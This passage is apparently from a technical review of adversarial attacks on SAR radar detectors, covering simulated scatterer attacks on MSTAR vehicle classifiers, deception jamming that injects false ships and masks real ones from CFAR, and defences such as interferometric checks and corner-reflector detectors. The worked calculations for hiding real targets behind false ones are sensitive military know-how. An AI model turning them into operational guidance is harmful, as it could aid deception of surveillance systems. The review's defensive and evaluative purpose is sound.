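The two kinds of pixel also combine their contents differently. If half the area in a camera pixel is white and half is black, the pixel is grey. A SAR pixel records the coherent sum of the echoes, meaning that their phases count as well as their strengths. With $a_k$ as the amplitude of echo $k$ and $\phi_k$ as its phase, the pixel's brightness is

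$$I = \Big|\sum_k a_k e^{i\phi_k}\Big|^2.$$

At a 5 cm wavelength, moving one of two equal reflectors 1.25 cm further from the radar turns full reinforcement of their echoes into complete cancellation. A printed pattern specifies the colour of each point but not its distance from the radar. Zhang and colleagues cite this kind of mismatch with SAR imaging as a reason not to paste optical patches into radar images.

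Nor can an attacker set neighbouring radar pixels independently, because a strong reflector spreads into the pixels around it. In the simplest form of SAR processing, a single point of peak brightness $I_0$ produces, at distance $x$ along one axis of the image,

$$I(x) = I_0\left[\frac{\sin(\pi x/r)}{\pi x/r}\right]^2,$$

where $r$ is the resolution. With 20 m resolution and 10 m pixels, the next pixel receives 41% of the peak brightness. A pixel 30 m away still receives 4.5%, so a reflector 1,000 times as bright as the sea would outshine the water there 45 times over. Real processing software usually reduces the distant part of this spread, at the cost of a wider central spot.

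This spreading blurs any fine pattern, but it also lets a small metal reflector dominate a radar cell 20 m wide if its echo is strong enough. A sheet of paper 1 m wide can't dominate a camera pixel of that size. Attacks on radar images of vehicles therefore often model a few small reflectors near the target instead of a printed sheet.

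## Vehicles in land clutter: what attacks on cropped images leave untested

Simulated attacks with a few small reflectors work well against vehicle classifiers. One attack from 2022 used three reflectors to change the label on 87% of its test images, each of which was cropped around a single centred vehicle. In a wide-area image, a detector first has to find the vehicle, and a limited literature search found no attack on a neural network that does this in large SAR scenes. The nearest equivalent, *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), uses colour photographs. It altered the texture and shape of vehicles to fool three designs of detector, and found that the more practical changes tended to be less effective.

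### Why vehicles are harder to find than ships

A vehicle is much smaller than a ship, and its echo competes with the strong echoes of trees, walls and fences. Some satellites now resolve 1 m. At that resolution, a vehicle 5 m long and 1 m wide would fill about five resolution cells, and Song, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Vehicle Target Detection Method for Wide-Area SAR Images* that a vehicle of this size is still very difficult to detect.

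CFAR needs a clear difference in brightness between a target and its surroundings, so Song and colleagues consider it poorly suited to complex land scenes. Suppose CFAR flags anything more than five times as bright as the average of the ring around it. On grass with a brightness of 1, it finds a vehicle with a brightness of 8. If a wall with a brightness of 20 fills a quarter of the ring, the average rises to 5.75 and the threshold to about 29. CFAR then misses the vehicle and may well report the wall.

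People also struggle to find vehicles in radar images. *Mix MSTAR* (2023), which introduced a dataset for testing vehicle detectors, rejected two public collections with 10 cm resolution because noise made it too hard for annotators to see where the vehicles were. Movement adds to the difficulty by blurring vehicles in the image, but the existing datasets mostly show parked ones.

### MSTAR and the ground under the vehicles

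Most research on attacking SAR classifiers uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). Two US military research agencies funded the programme, and a Sandia National Laboratories airborne radar collected the images in the 1990s. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, describe the part that most studies use. It has ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a bulldozer and a truck, imaged from all sides at 0.3 m resolution. Most of the cropped images, called chips, are 128 pixels square, or about 26 m on the ground. The usual split has 2,747 chips for training, taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal, and 2,425 for testing, taken at 15 degrees.

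Classifiers now label more than 99% of MSTAR chips correctly, but they may do so partly by recognising the terrain around the vehicles. The radar imaged each type of vehicle from many angles in one place, so the terrain in a chip indicates the label. *Mix MSTAR* trained a classifier to tell 20 vehicle variants apart and mapped which parts of the chips it relied on. The classifier recognised two variants of the T-72 tank 98.8% and 100% of the time, apparently from vehicle tracks and unusual vegetation nearby. For two other T-72 variants without such clues, its accuracy was 73.2% and 66.7%.

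Brightness can also reveal a vehicle's class. The standard MSTAR software adjusts each image separately and tends to make chips of the BRDM-2, an armoured car, brighter than the rest. A network can learn that a bright chip is probably a BRDM-2 without learning anything about the vehicle.

### The same vehicles in larger scenes

MSTAR also includes 100 larger images of fields, woods and buildings with no labelled vehicles. *Mix MSTAR* built a detection dataset by tracing the outline of each vehicle and its shadow, cutting both out of the chip and placing them in one of these scenes. It matched the brightness of the chips and scenes by comparing grassland in each, then smoothed the edges. The dataset contains 5,392 vehicles of 20 types, 11 of them variants of the T-72, with 66 scenes for training and 34 for testing.

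The images are composites of vehicle chips pasted onto real backgrounds. The radar recorded the chips and the scenes in different modes, so their phases don't match. Pasting also leaves out the echoes that would bounce between a vehicle and a nearby wall. The team kept vehicles clear of trees, buildings and their shadows, so the dataset has no cases like a tank parked half under a canopy. Each scene covers roughly 300 by 360 m, and the whole dataset has about 500 vehicles per square kilometre. A real search area would be mostly empty, with far more chances for a false alarm per vehicle.

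*Mix MSTAR* reports clean scores for nine detectors, which range from 61.0% to 75.4% mAP50. The table gives four of them.

| Detector | mAP50 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated RetinaNet | 61.0% | 31.0% | 89.4% |
| R3Det | 70.9% | 22.3% | 97.1% |
| ROI Transformer | 75.2% | 46.9% | 93.3% |
| Oriented RepPoints | 75.4% | 34.7% | 95.3% |

The precision looks very poor, largely because the team let a detector keep several boxes on one vehicle if the labels differed. A tank that the detector reports as both a T-72 and a T-62 therefore adds one correct box and one false one.

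Most of the lost mAP50 comes from the 11 T-72 variants, which average about 53% across the nine detectors, compared with 94% for the other nine types. The detectors usually locate a vehicle correctly but often get its exact type wrong. The same happened on an image made by joining 25 original MSTAR chips, where ROI Transformer located all 25 vehicles but mislabelled five, all T-72s.

Song and colleagues built a similar dataset with only ten types, and their detector scored 95.6%. They pasted in whole rectangular chips, including the ground, and warn that a detector might use the chips' visible edges as a clue. They also expect real scenes to be harder.

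### Attacks with simulated scatterers

A scatterer is anything that sends radar energy back, such as a metal corner or a flat plate. Peng and colleagues describe each added scatterer by seven numbers, which cover its strength, position, length, orientation and how its echo varies with frequency and viewing angle. A standard scattering model turns these numbers, together called $\Theta$, into a small radar image $I(\Theta)$. The attack adds that image to the chip $x$ and looks for the scatterers that most increase the loss $L$ of the classifier $f$ on the correct label $y$:

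$$\max_{\Theta}\; L\big(f(x + I(\Theta)),\, y\big).$$

This is harder than changing pixels freely, because a scatterer always produces a bright spot of a certain shape. The search can easily get stuck, so the software starts from 100 random arrangements, varies its step size and sometimes accepts a step that makes the result worse.

The team tested 1,000 chips that all eight of their classifiers had labelled correctly. One scatterer changed the label on 53.7% of them on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. When they designed the three scatterers against one classifier and tested them on another, the average fell to 25.7%.

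The spots also survive image processing better than faint noise does. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, reduced the three-scatterer rate from 87.2% to 62.7% and the rate for PGD's faint noise from 53.8% to 7.6%. Training one classifier on PGD images also did little to defend it against the spots. Its accuracy against three scatterers rose from 8.1% to only 10.9%, compared with 46.3% after training on scatterer attacks.

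These attacks are more physically realistic than pixel noise, but less so than the paper suggests. Peng and colleagues add the scatterers' brightness to the vehicle's, and justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform. But that linearity applies only before the software discards phase. If the vehicle's echo in a pixel has amplitude 1 and the scatterer's has amplitude 0.5, their method always gives 1.5, while the true result could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, depending on phase.

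Some of their scatterers also end up in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would receive almost no signal to reflect. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, dealt with this by requiring every scatterer to sit on the vehicle itself. They add a term to the objective,

$$\max_{\Theta}\; L\big(f(x + I(\Theta)),\, y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(p_i),$$

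where $N$ is the number of scatterers, $p_i$ is the position of scatterer $i$, and $\lambda$ is a weight. The score $S$ has the same maximum value everywhere on the vehicle and falls off outside it. A scatterer can therefore move freely across the vehicle, but the second term pulls it back if it drifts off.

Ye and colleagues simulated the attack on 100 chips and nine classifiers. They report significantly higher success rates than the 2022 method but show the rates only in a bar chart. The design of the comparison also favours their attack, because they deleted any scatterer that was off the vehicle before scoring, and the older method was not designed to keep scatterers on the vehicle. The result therefore shows how much the older attack relied on unrealistic positions more than it shows which search method is better.

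### When the attacker doesn't know the viewing angle

Both attacks assume that the attacker knows where the radar will be. SAIPAS, the simulation by Lemeire and colleagues, drops this assumption. A corner reflector is bright only over a limited range of directions, so the software looks for one fixed arrangement that works on average over many views:

$$\max_{\Theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_n + I_n(\Theta)),\, y\big).$$

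Here $N$ is the number of views, $x_n$ is the vehicle seen from angle $n$, and $I_n(\Theta)$ is how the reflectors would look from that angle.

In the 2026 revision of the paper, four reflectors fooled a SAR classifier called AConvNet 69.1% of the time. Four reflectors in random arrangements with the same all-round coverage fooled it only 7.4% of the time. This control shows that bright spots alone rarely change the label and that the attack depends on an arrangement fitted to the classifier.

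The paper also reports that a single reflector succeeded 99.2% of the time when the exact angle was known, although it was tested on the same image used to design it. The rate fell to 47.3% when the true angle could be up to 45 degrees off in either direction. Earlier success rates came from the easier case, where each attack was designed and scored at a single angle.

SAIPAS still assumes precise positioning. It leaves out shadows and the echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the hull. Lemeire and colleagues also expect the attack to weaken if the vehicle moves relative to its background, as it would by driving to another field.

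### A wrong label is not a missed vehicle

An MSTAR classifier assigns every image to one of ten vehicle classes. It has no class for an empty scene, so an attack can only change which vehicle it reports. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels an attacked image of a rocket launcher as a tank with 97.4% confidence.

Suppose a detector gives a box a score of 0.8 for "rocket launcher" and 0.1 for "tank", and a scatterer swaps the two scores. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector still reports a vehicle in the right place, but the usual scoring rules count the launcher as missed and the tank as a false alarm. An attack could therefore sharply lower a detector's mAP50 while the operator still saw every vehicle marked on the map. A useful test would count a vehicle as missed only if no box of any type covered it.

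Adding scatterers should also usually make a vehicle harder to hide, because their echoes create bright spots that stand out from grass or bare soil. CFAR would then be more likely to flag the vehicle. A neural detector might respond differently, since it also uses shape and shadow, but none of these papers tested one.

Depending on its training data, a detector might even draw a separate box around a reflector beside the vehicle. The Mix MSTAR team put corner reflectors in their scenes and did not label them as targets, so a detector trained on those scenes might learn to ignore them. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024), which studies how to detect Ye and colleagues' attack, calls the scatterers imperceptible because people find SAR images hard to interpret. But an analyst can see a bright dot without being able to explain it, and a detector's job is largely to find bright dots.

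Brightness scaling also matters. Peng and colleagues rescale each chip so that its brightest pixel equals 1, which means a very strong scatterer darkens the rest of the vehicle. They limited scatterer strength to avoid this, and when they relaxed the limit, the success rate of a single scatterer rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. The darkening probably accounts for part of the rise. Mix MSTAR uses one fixed brightness scale for every scene and shows anything above a cut-off as white, so a strong scatterer would not darken the vehicle next to it.

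In some situations, a wrong label would be enough to hide a vehicle from an operator. Some systems may pass each detected vehicle to a separate classifier, and an operator looking only for rocket launchers may filter out everything else. A launcher labelled as a truck would then disappear from the results even though the detector had found it.

Song and colleagues' detector has a different weak point, a first stage that classifies each tile as containing vehicles or empty and skips those it classifies as empty. This cut the processing time for their 23 test images from 13.2 to 5.4 seconds, but one misclassification can hide every vehicle in a tile. Because the first stage is a classifier with an "empty" class, methods from the chip literature might apply to it. However, the attacker would have to make the tile look emptier, which is difficult to do by adding reflectors.

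### When the background changes

*SRAW-Attack* (January 2026) found that SAR classifiers can give more weight to the background than to the vehicle. Its method exploits this by warping the image slightly, and it allows larger shifts in the background than on the target. With full access to each of eight MSTAR classifiers, it succeeded 78.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.1% for the next-best attack. The paper describes physical use of the method as challenging.

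SRAW uses heatmaps to show the role of the background but does not measure how much each region contributes. The T-72 results in *Mix MSTAR* are better evidence, because accuracy fell where the terrain gave no clue. SRAW may also have encouraged reliance on the background by splitting MSTAR at random, since nearly identical views of one vehicle on the same piece of ground could appear in both training and testing.

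Peng and colleagues found that a single scatterer succeeded only 20.9% of the time when it started in the background, compared with 45.6% when it started on the vehicle or its shadow. Both this result and the SRAW finding can be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. A classifier may use grass and tracks across the whole chip, and one extra dot leaves nearly all of that background unchanged, while warping disturbs all of it.

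In a wide-area search, a classifier that relies on the background to recognise a T-72, such as the tracks beside it, will do worse when the tank is somewhere else, even without an attack. An attack that works by disturbing those tracks will also have nothing to disturb in the new place. Its success on MSTAR chips may therefore depend more on the background at one 1990s test site than on the tanks themselves.

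This doesn't make detectors safe. They may be less accurate on unaltered vehicles, and they can learn new correlations, such as that vehicles tend to be near roads. But they train on scenes that are mostly clutter, so they have to learn how a vehicle differs from a bush or a wall. An MSTAR classifier doesn't have to learn this, because every chip it is given contains a vehicle.

Mix MSTAR would allow a fairly easy first test. Its labels already mark which vehicles are close to corner reflectors and which are close to trees or buildings, although the paper does not report separate scores for these groups. Researchers could compare detector scores across the groups, then add SAIPAS-style reflectors to the test vehicles, with random arrangements as a control. They would need to count misclassified vehicles separately from the failures that Zhang and colleagues saw with their ship patch. Judging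 by the results on chips, misclassification might well be the most common failure.

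## False ships and vehicles injected by jamming

A corner reflector makes a bright spot only where it stands, but a jammer transmits its own signals, so it can make a ship or vehicle appear some distance away on empty water or grass. Engineers call this deception jamming, and they were working on it long before anyone wrote about adversarial examples. It is mainly used for fabrication, but it can also cause suppression, because a false ship can make CFAR software miss a real one nearby. The little evidence on neural detectors suggests that they readily report false ships but don't necessarily miss the real ones.

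### How a false ship gets into the image

A deception jammer intercepts the radar's pulse, alters a copy and sends it back. Digital memories developed in the 1990s made these copies nearly perfect, according to Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*. They model the signal that reaches the radar as

$$r(t) = \sum_{i=0}^{M} A_i\, s(t-\tau_i)\, e^{j(2\pi f_i t+\phi_i)} + \eta(t),$$

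where $s(t)$ is the radar's pulse and $\eta(t)$ is noise. The term $i=0$ is the echo of the real target, and the others come from the jammer. Each has its own strength $A_i$, delay $\tau_i$, frequency shift $f_i$ and phase $\phi_i$. The radar records only the sum, in which the false terms have the same form as the real one.

A SAR's software combines echoes from the whole pass, so to deceive it, a jammer must send false echoes that change throughout the pass as echoes from the false position would. Calatrava and colleagues consider SAR inherently hard to jam for this reason. If the false echoes do match, the software forms a bright point at the false position, and many such points together can look like a ship. *A Multi-Feature Fusion Performance Evaluation Method for SAR Deception Jamming* (2025) explains that the false object comes out blurred, displaced or unnaturally bright when the jammer's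 estimates of the radar's motion or signal are slightly wrong.

Adding a false ship to a radar image is easier than darkening a real one, because the jamming signal doesn't have to cancel an existing echo. *Design and implementation of deception jamming signal generator against SAR* (2012) reports laboratory and outdoor experiments in which a generator produced false SAR targets continuously in real time. By contrast, Russian wartime jamming near the port of Sevastopol produced intense flares in Sentinel-1 images, according to *Detection-Oriented Evaluation of SAR Dexterous Barrage Jamming Effectiveness* (2025). The flares covered the area but did not imitate ships.

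False vehicles are harder to make convincing than false ships. A real vehicle blocks the radar beam and leaves a dark shadow on the ground behind it. A jammer can add a false vehicle to the image, but the ground behind it still reflects the radar's pulses, so there is no shadow unless the jammer also cancels those echoes. A missing shadow is much less noticeable on calm water, which is already dark.

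### How a false ship hides a real one from CFAR

Cell-averaging CFAR, the simplest version, sets its threshold by multiplying the average power of $N$ background pixels, called reference cells, by a fixed factor $\alpha$:

$$T = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} x_k.$$

If the clutter has the exponential distribution of single-look speckle, the probability that an empty pixel exceeds the threshold is

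$$P_{\text{fa}} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)^{-N}.$$

With 16 reference cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, this gives

$$\alpha = 16\,\big(10^{6/16}-1\big) \approx 21.9.$$

A factor of 13.8 would be enough if the true average of the clutter were known. An average estimated from only 16 cells is uncertain, so the factor has to be larger.

In the next table, the clutter has an average power of 1 and a real ship has a power of 100. Each false ship also has a power of 100 and fills one reference cell.

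| False ships among the 16 reference cells | Average of the cells | Threshold | Real ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 22 | Detected |
| 1 | 7.2 | 158 | Missed |
| 2 | 13.4 | 293 | Missed |

The real ship's echo hasn't changed, but one false ship has raised the threshold above it. The real ship can also hide the false one. If the real ship lies among the false ship's reference cells, the false ship's threshold is also 158, and CFAR reports neither ship. With a power of 200, the false ship would exceed that threshold and raise the real ship's to about 295, so the operator would see only the false ship, in the wrong place.

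Real ships can mask each other in the same way in a crowded anchorage, so engineers have developed versions of CFAR that resist masking. One version discards the brightest reference cells before averaging. In the example, discarding one cell would bring the threshold back to roughly its old level, although a second false ship would raise it again. Using more cells also helps. With 100 cells, $\alpha$ is about 14.8 and one false ship raises the threshold to only 29, so CFAR still detects the real ship. But a larger ring is more likely to include land, other ships or a change in the sea.

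Fang, Bi and colleagues (2017), in *Jamming Technique of Multiple False Targets Against CFAR Detection in SAR Images*, studied this effect with a different version, two-parameter CFAR. It uses both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the reference cells, and flags a pixel of value $x$ if

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} \geq T_0.$$

They calculate that false targets with powers $P_1$ to $P_M$ raise the effective threshold to

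$$T' = T_0 + \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P_m.$$

This formula probably understates the masking, because it assumes that false targets leave $\sigma$ unchanged. Suppose 16 cells contain clutter with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and $T_0$ is 4.3. A pixel then needs a value of about 5.3 to be detected. If a false target with a value of 100 replaces one cell, the formula gives a required value of about 11.5, so a ship with a value of 100 would still be detected. But the false target also raises the standard deviation to about 24, which raises the required value to about 110, and the detector misses the ship.

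Fang and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated scene 400 m square with nine bright targets standing in for vehicles such as tanks.

| Jamming | Real targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 3 |
| Weakest | 4 of 9 | 13 |
| Intermediate | 1 of 9 | 27 |
| Strongest | 0 of 9 | 47 |

The jamming hid the vehicles, but an operator who saw 47 detections in such a small area would probably suspect interference, even without knowing where the vehicles were. The result applies to one kind of CFAR, and a version that discards bright reference cells might have detected more of the real targets.

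### Do neural detectors have the same weakness?

A neural detector doesn't calculate its threshold from a ring of pixels, so the CFAR formula doesn't apply to it. A false ship might still affect whether it detects a real one. If software scales each tile to its brightest pixel, a very strong false ship makes everything else in the tile darker. Many detectors also keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring boxes, so a large number of false ships could push real ones off the list.

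Some systems inherit this weakness from CFAR. If CFAR selects the candidates and a network only filters them, the network cannot recover a masked ship. The training labels in xView3-SAR also came from CFAR, so they may omit ships that masked each other. A network trained on those labels could learn to ignore real ships in tight groups.

The most relevant results come from *Research on simulation and evaluation method of SAR typical active jamming* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, *Systems Engineering and Electronics*, December 2025). It compared eight kinds of simulated jamming by their effect on image similarity and on a detector's precision and recall. Its references include the YOLOv8 detector and the ship datasets SSDD and HRSID, so the test probably used a neural detector on ship images. The table gives five of the paper's nine conditions, and its last column is calculated from the published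 precision and recall.

| Jamming | Average pixel value | Precision | Recall | False boxes per 100 real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 94.6% | 88.3% | 5 |
| Noise | 46.3 | 93.9% | 68.6% | 4 |
| Stepped frequency shift | 94.7 | 69.3% | 75.3% | 33 |
| Micro-motion modulation | 64.0 | 82.9% | 66.5% | 14 |
| Deception | 32.4 | 77.2% | 88.4% | 26 |

Deception jamming added about 21 false boxes per 100 real objects and left recall unchanged. Noise jamming hid about a fifth of the objects but added no false ones. The paper gives confidence values of 0.93 for deception and 0.00 for noise, which appear to be the detector's average confidence in the false objects.

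The other seven kinds of jamming each lowered recall by 10 to 22 percentage points. The jamming may have covered some of the real objects rather than causing CFAR-style masking. Stepped frequency shifts, for example, made the image more than twice as bright on average.

The deception result is encouraging for neural detectors, but it doesn't show that they resist masking, because the false objects may have been too far from the real ones to interfere with them. Researchers could test this by adding a false ship to the same image at different distances from a real one and recording the detector's confidence score for the real ship each time. Running CFAR, the traditional detector, on the same images would show whether the false ship was close enough to mask the real one from CFAR.

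### Detecting the jamming instead of the ship

Some studies of jamming use "detection" to mean noticing the jamming. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Convex-Decomposition-Based Evaluation of SAR Scene Deception Jamming Oriented to Detection*, tested scene deception, which lays a copy of ordinary surroundings over whatever the jammer is protecting. They added simulated jamming in the shape of trees, buildings or aircraft to real airborne radar images with 10 cm resolution. A ResNet classifier then labelled blocks of the images as jammed or clean, so its detection rate measures how often it recognised the jamming, not whether a detector could find a vehicle underneath.

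The team compared this rate with an index of how well the jamming blends in, which they call the scene deception degree:

$$D = 0.23(1-D_1) + 0.23(1-D_2) + 0.13\,D_3 + 0.41(1-D_4).$$

Here $D_1$, $D_2$ and $D_4$ measure differences between the jammed area and its background in brightness, texture and graininess, and $D_3$ measures how well the edges match. The classifier recognised all the jamming with an index below 0.4. Above that, the recognition rate fell by about 10 percentage points for every 0.1 rise in the index, to about 70% at 0.7. The paper's abstract wrongly describes jamming below 0.4 as undetectable.

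These detection rates are hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. All 360 test images are jammed, according to the paper's breakdown by jamming strength and shape, so a classifier that labelled every image as jammed would score 100%. The team also used these images to set the weights in the index, by fitting it to experts' ratings of how well the jamming in each image was hidden. The index may predict detection rates less well on new images.

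Graininess has the largest weight, 0.41. Zhu and colleagues argue that jamming laid over real ground makes the image smoother, but their derivation adds the two signals' brightness, whereas echoes in a SAR image add with their phases. The sum of two independent echoes with full speckle is just as grainy as either one. The smoother areas in the paper's images may come from the templates. If so, a jammer with grainier templates would be harder to recognise by graininess.

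The 2025 study of barrage jamming that mentions Sevastopol measures whether a detector finds the protected vehicles. It placed bright artificial flares over 13 vehicles in a forest and 9 in a city, then ran CFAR on the resulting 426 images. The detection rate fell by about 35% to 45% for each 0.1 rise in the study's suppression index. Part of this relation follows from how the index is defined, because it takes account of how much of each vehicle CFAR still detects.

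### Is a perfect copy an adversarial attack?

If a jammer produces a flawless radar image of a ship on empty water, the detector draws a box around the false ship, and a skilled analyst would too.

One view is that injecting false ships by jamming is not an adversarial attack on the detector, because the detector correctly reports what the image shows. The error arose in the radar's measurement, and no better detector could correct it from the image alone. If a scene contains 10 real ships and 10 perfect copies, any detector that reports all the real ships will also report all the copies, so its precision can't exceed 50%. An adversarial pattern instead exploits a fault in the model, and an analyst looking at the same pixels might see only clutter.

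Others might reply that an operator wants to know where ships are, not which pixels look like ships. An attacker who deliberately chooses the detector's input to make it report an object that isn't there is fabricating a detection, however good the copy is. Copies are also rarely flawless. If a false ship is blurred in a way that no real ship would be, a detector that ignores the blur has a weakness that the attacker is exploiting.

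Jammers can also deliver adversarial patterns optimized to fool a model. In *An Active Jammer-based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined a jamming signal with a target's echo before forming the image, and used a search program to adjust the signal so that a classifier would mislabel the target. On MSTAR's vehicle images, the attack succeeded 90.88% of the time on average, and at best 75.57% of the time when transferred to another network. This drop suggests that the attack depends partly on the particular model. By contrast, a faithful copy of a ship should fool most good ship detectors, because all of them have learned what ships look like.

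The same false ship can belong to either category, depending on its effect. If CFAR reports it as a ship, CFAR has processed the image correctly. But if it causes CFAR to miss a real ship beside it that is still clearly visible in the image, the attack has exploited how CFAR sets its threshold.

Discarding bright reference cells can reduce masking, and adversarial training may help against patterns that exploit a neural network. Neither helps against a false ship that perfectly copies a real one. A detector trained to reject perfect copies would also learn to reject real ships, so defending against these copies requires information that an ordinary radar image doesn't contain.

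### Networks that look for flaws in the copies

Imperfect copies leave clues in the image that several recent networks try to find. *MFE-STN* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that fits in front of an existing image classifier. It separates the target's overall shape from finer detail, brings these features into a common form, and compensates for the local distortions that jamming introduces. The team built a simulated dataset from seven kinds of mismatch between the jammer's signal and the radar's. The module raised the average F1 score by 12.19% on the four target classes used in training and also improved results on two unseen classes.

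*A Scattering Feature-Enhanced Network for SAR Deceptive Jamming Discrimination* (Pu, Wu and colleagues, revised May 2026) presents SF-ViT, which uses two physical clues to identify false targets. The jammer stays in one place while its false targets appear elsewhere, which changes how their echoes are distributed along the flight path. The template used to create a false target also scatters differently from a real object. One module amplifies these differences, and a small vision transformer then classifies the target as real or false. The table gives accuracy on the team's own dataset, with the average taken over seven noise levels.

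| Network | Noisiest images | Cleanest images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 68.84% | 94.22% | 82.91% |
| ResNet50 with the scattering module | 82.16% | 97.24% | 90.70% |
| Ordinary vision transformer | 87.94% | 93.47% | 89.95% |
| SF-ViT | 90.95% | 97.49% | 94.97% |

The scattering module accounts for much of the improvement. Adding it to ResNet50, an older and larger network, raised average accuracy by nearly eight points and made it almost as accurate as SF-ViT on the cleanest images. The scores are all multiples of 1/398, so there were probably 398 test images at each noise level. The margin of error on a single score near 95% would then be about two percentage points.

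Both networks were tested on simulated jamming, so their scores show how well they recognise the flaws in the simulations. Real equipment may introduce other flaws, and a better jammer may introduce fewer. Pu and colleagues' examples are images of single targets, including vehicles from MSTAR, so they don't show how SF-ViT would perform on a detector's output from a whole scene.

Accuracy of 95% may also be too low for routine use, because false ships are likely to be rare. Suppose a scene contains 100 real ships and 5 false ones, and the network classifies 95% of each correctly. Using it as a filter would remove about five false ships but also suppress about five real ones, without any further effort by the attacker. An attacker who knew about the filter might also try to make a real ship look false. Marking suspicious detections for an analyst would be safer than deleting them.

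### Checking where the signal came from

A second antenna gives the operator evidence that even a flawless copy may not be able to fake. If one antenna transmits and two receive, the phase difference between the echoes they receive from a point $P$ is

$$\Delta\phi(P) = \frac{2\pi}{\lambda}\big[d_1(P)-d_2(P)\big],$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances from the point to the two antennas and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. Real ships in different places should have different values. False ships from one jammer all share the jammer's value, because that is where their signals came from. Suppose ships at three positions should have phase differences of 40, 110 and 200 degrees, but all three show 70. The likeliest explanation is a single transmitter somewhere else.

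*Deceptive jamming detection for SAR based on cross-track interferometry* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2018) uses this near-constant phase to pick out false targets. It tests the method in simulations based on TanDEM-X, a pair of German radar satellites that fly in formation. *Discrimination algorithm of false target jamming based on interferometry phase* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2017) studies a similar check for a radar with three antennas.

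Phase repeats every 360 degrees, so a false ship in the right place could pass this check by chance. In *A Cooperative Countermeasure of Multiple Jammers*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2023) showed in simulation that several jammers working together can also defeat some multi-antenna defences. The check is impossible for many scenes because they have no second recording. A Sentinel-1 satellite, for example, has one radar antenna, so a monitoring service that relies on its standard images can't use the check.

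Radars can also vary their pulses to make copying harder, a preventive measure that Calatrava and colleagues review. If a jammer replays an old pulse, its signal no longer matches the pulse the radar is using. Neither varying the pulses nor adding a second antenna would expose a metal decoy floating on the water, because the decoy reflects each new pulse from the place where it appears in the image.

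## Physical decoys: corner reflectors at sea and radar decoys in Ukraine

A physical decoy avoids the hardest part of deception jamming, which is sending false echoes that change correctly throughout the radar's pass. The decoy's echoes change correctly because it reflects the radar's own pulses from where it floats or stands. Russian forces put radar reflectors beside bridges in 2022, and in September 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reportedly blamed new Russian decoys for a rise in false positives in its SAR images. Nobody has established publicly whether those errors came from software, human analysts or both.

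### Why a small reflector can look like a ship

A corner reflector has three flat metal faces at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. Each face reverses one component of the direction in which a radar wave is travelling:

$$(a,b,c)\to(-a,b,c)\to(-a,-b,c)\to(-a,-b,-c).$$

After three bounces, the wave travels straight back to the radar. A single flat plate reverses only one component of the wave's direction, so it sends the wave back only if it faces the radar squarely. The paths through a corner reflector also have the same length, so the echoes arrive in step and reinforce each other, making the reflector far brighter than its size would suggest.

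In a coarse image, a small object with a strong echo can look the same as a larger one with a weaker echo. At Sentinel-1's resolution of about 20 m, a 20 m steel boat and a single reflector would both appear as a spot a few pixels wide, and several reflectors can merge into a longer shape. *CSBBNet* (2025), which describes a neural detector for corner reflectors, notes that their echoes can resemble those of a ship's bridge, masts and sides.

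A vehicle is smaller than one Sentinel-1 pixel, so a decoy that appears as a single bright spot could be mistaken for a vehicle in a Sentinel-1 image. In an image sharp enough to show a vehicle's shape and shadow, a convincing decoy has to reproduce the pattern of the vehicle's echoes as well as their total strength.

Reflectors often appear as bright crosses because their strong signal spreads into other pixels mainly along the two axes of the image. In the simplest form of SAR processing, with 20 m resolution, a pixel 30 m away along one axis receives 4.5% of the peak brightness. A pixel 30 m away along both axes receives 4.5% of that, or 0.2% of the peak, so the diagonals stay much darker.

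### A detector that draws crosses

CSBBNet finds reflectors by their cross shape. An ordinary detector describes an object as a rectangle, using four numbers for its position, width and height. CSBBNet describes a reflector as two bars that share a centre, each with its own width and height, which takes six numbers. If both bars are 12 pixels long and 2 wide, the cross covers 44 pixels, while the square around it covers 144. The square contains mostly water and perhaps part of the next reflector.

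During training, the software compares each bar with the correct one:

$$L = \frac{C_h + \gamma\, C_v}{2^{\gamma}}.$$

Here $C_h$ and $C_v$ are losses that grow as the predicted horizontal and vertical bars overlap less with the correct ones. The switch $\gamma$ is 1 for a reflector and 0 for a ship, which gets an ordinary rectangle. Using two bars makes the loss more sensitive to small errors. If the cross in the example is two pixels too far to the right, the horizontal bars still overlap by 71%, but the vertical bars don't overlap, so the average is 36%. The squares around the crosses would still overlap by 71%.

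Public datasets rarely label corner reflectors, so the team simulated the echoes of reflector groups and added them to real SAR images. The dataset has 4,093 images with 40,816 reflectors and 7,452 ships. The original images keep the phase of the echoes, so the combined images are more realistic than if the team had only added brightness values. But the method assumes static reflectors, whereas real ones rock on the waves, which can blur or shift their echoes. The dataset also has more than five reflectors for every ship. Most real scenes would contain few reflectors or none, so a larger share of CSBBNet's reflector detections would be false than on this dataset.

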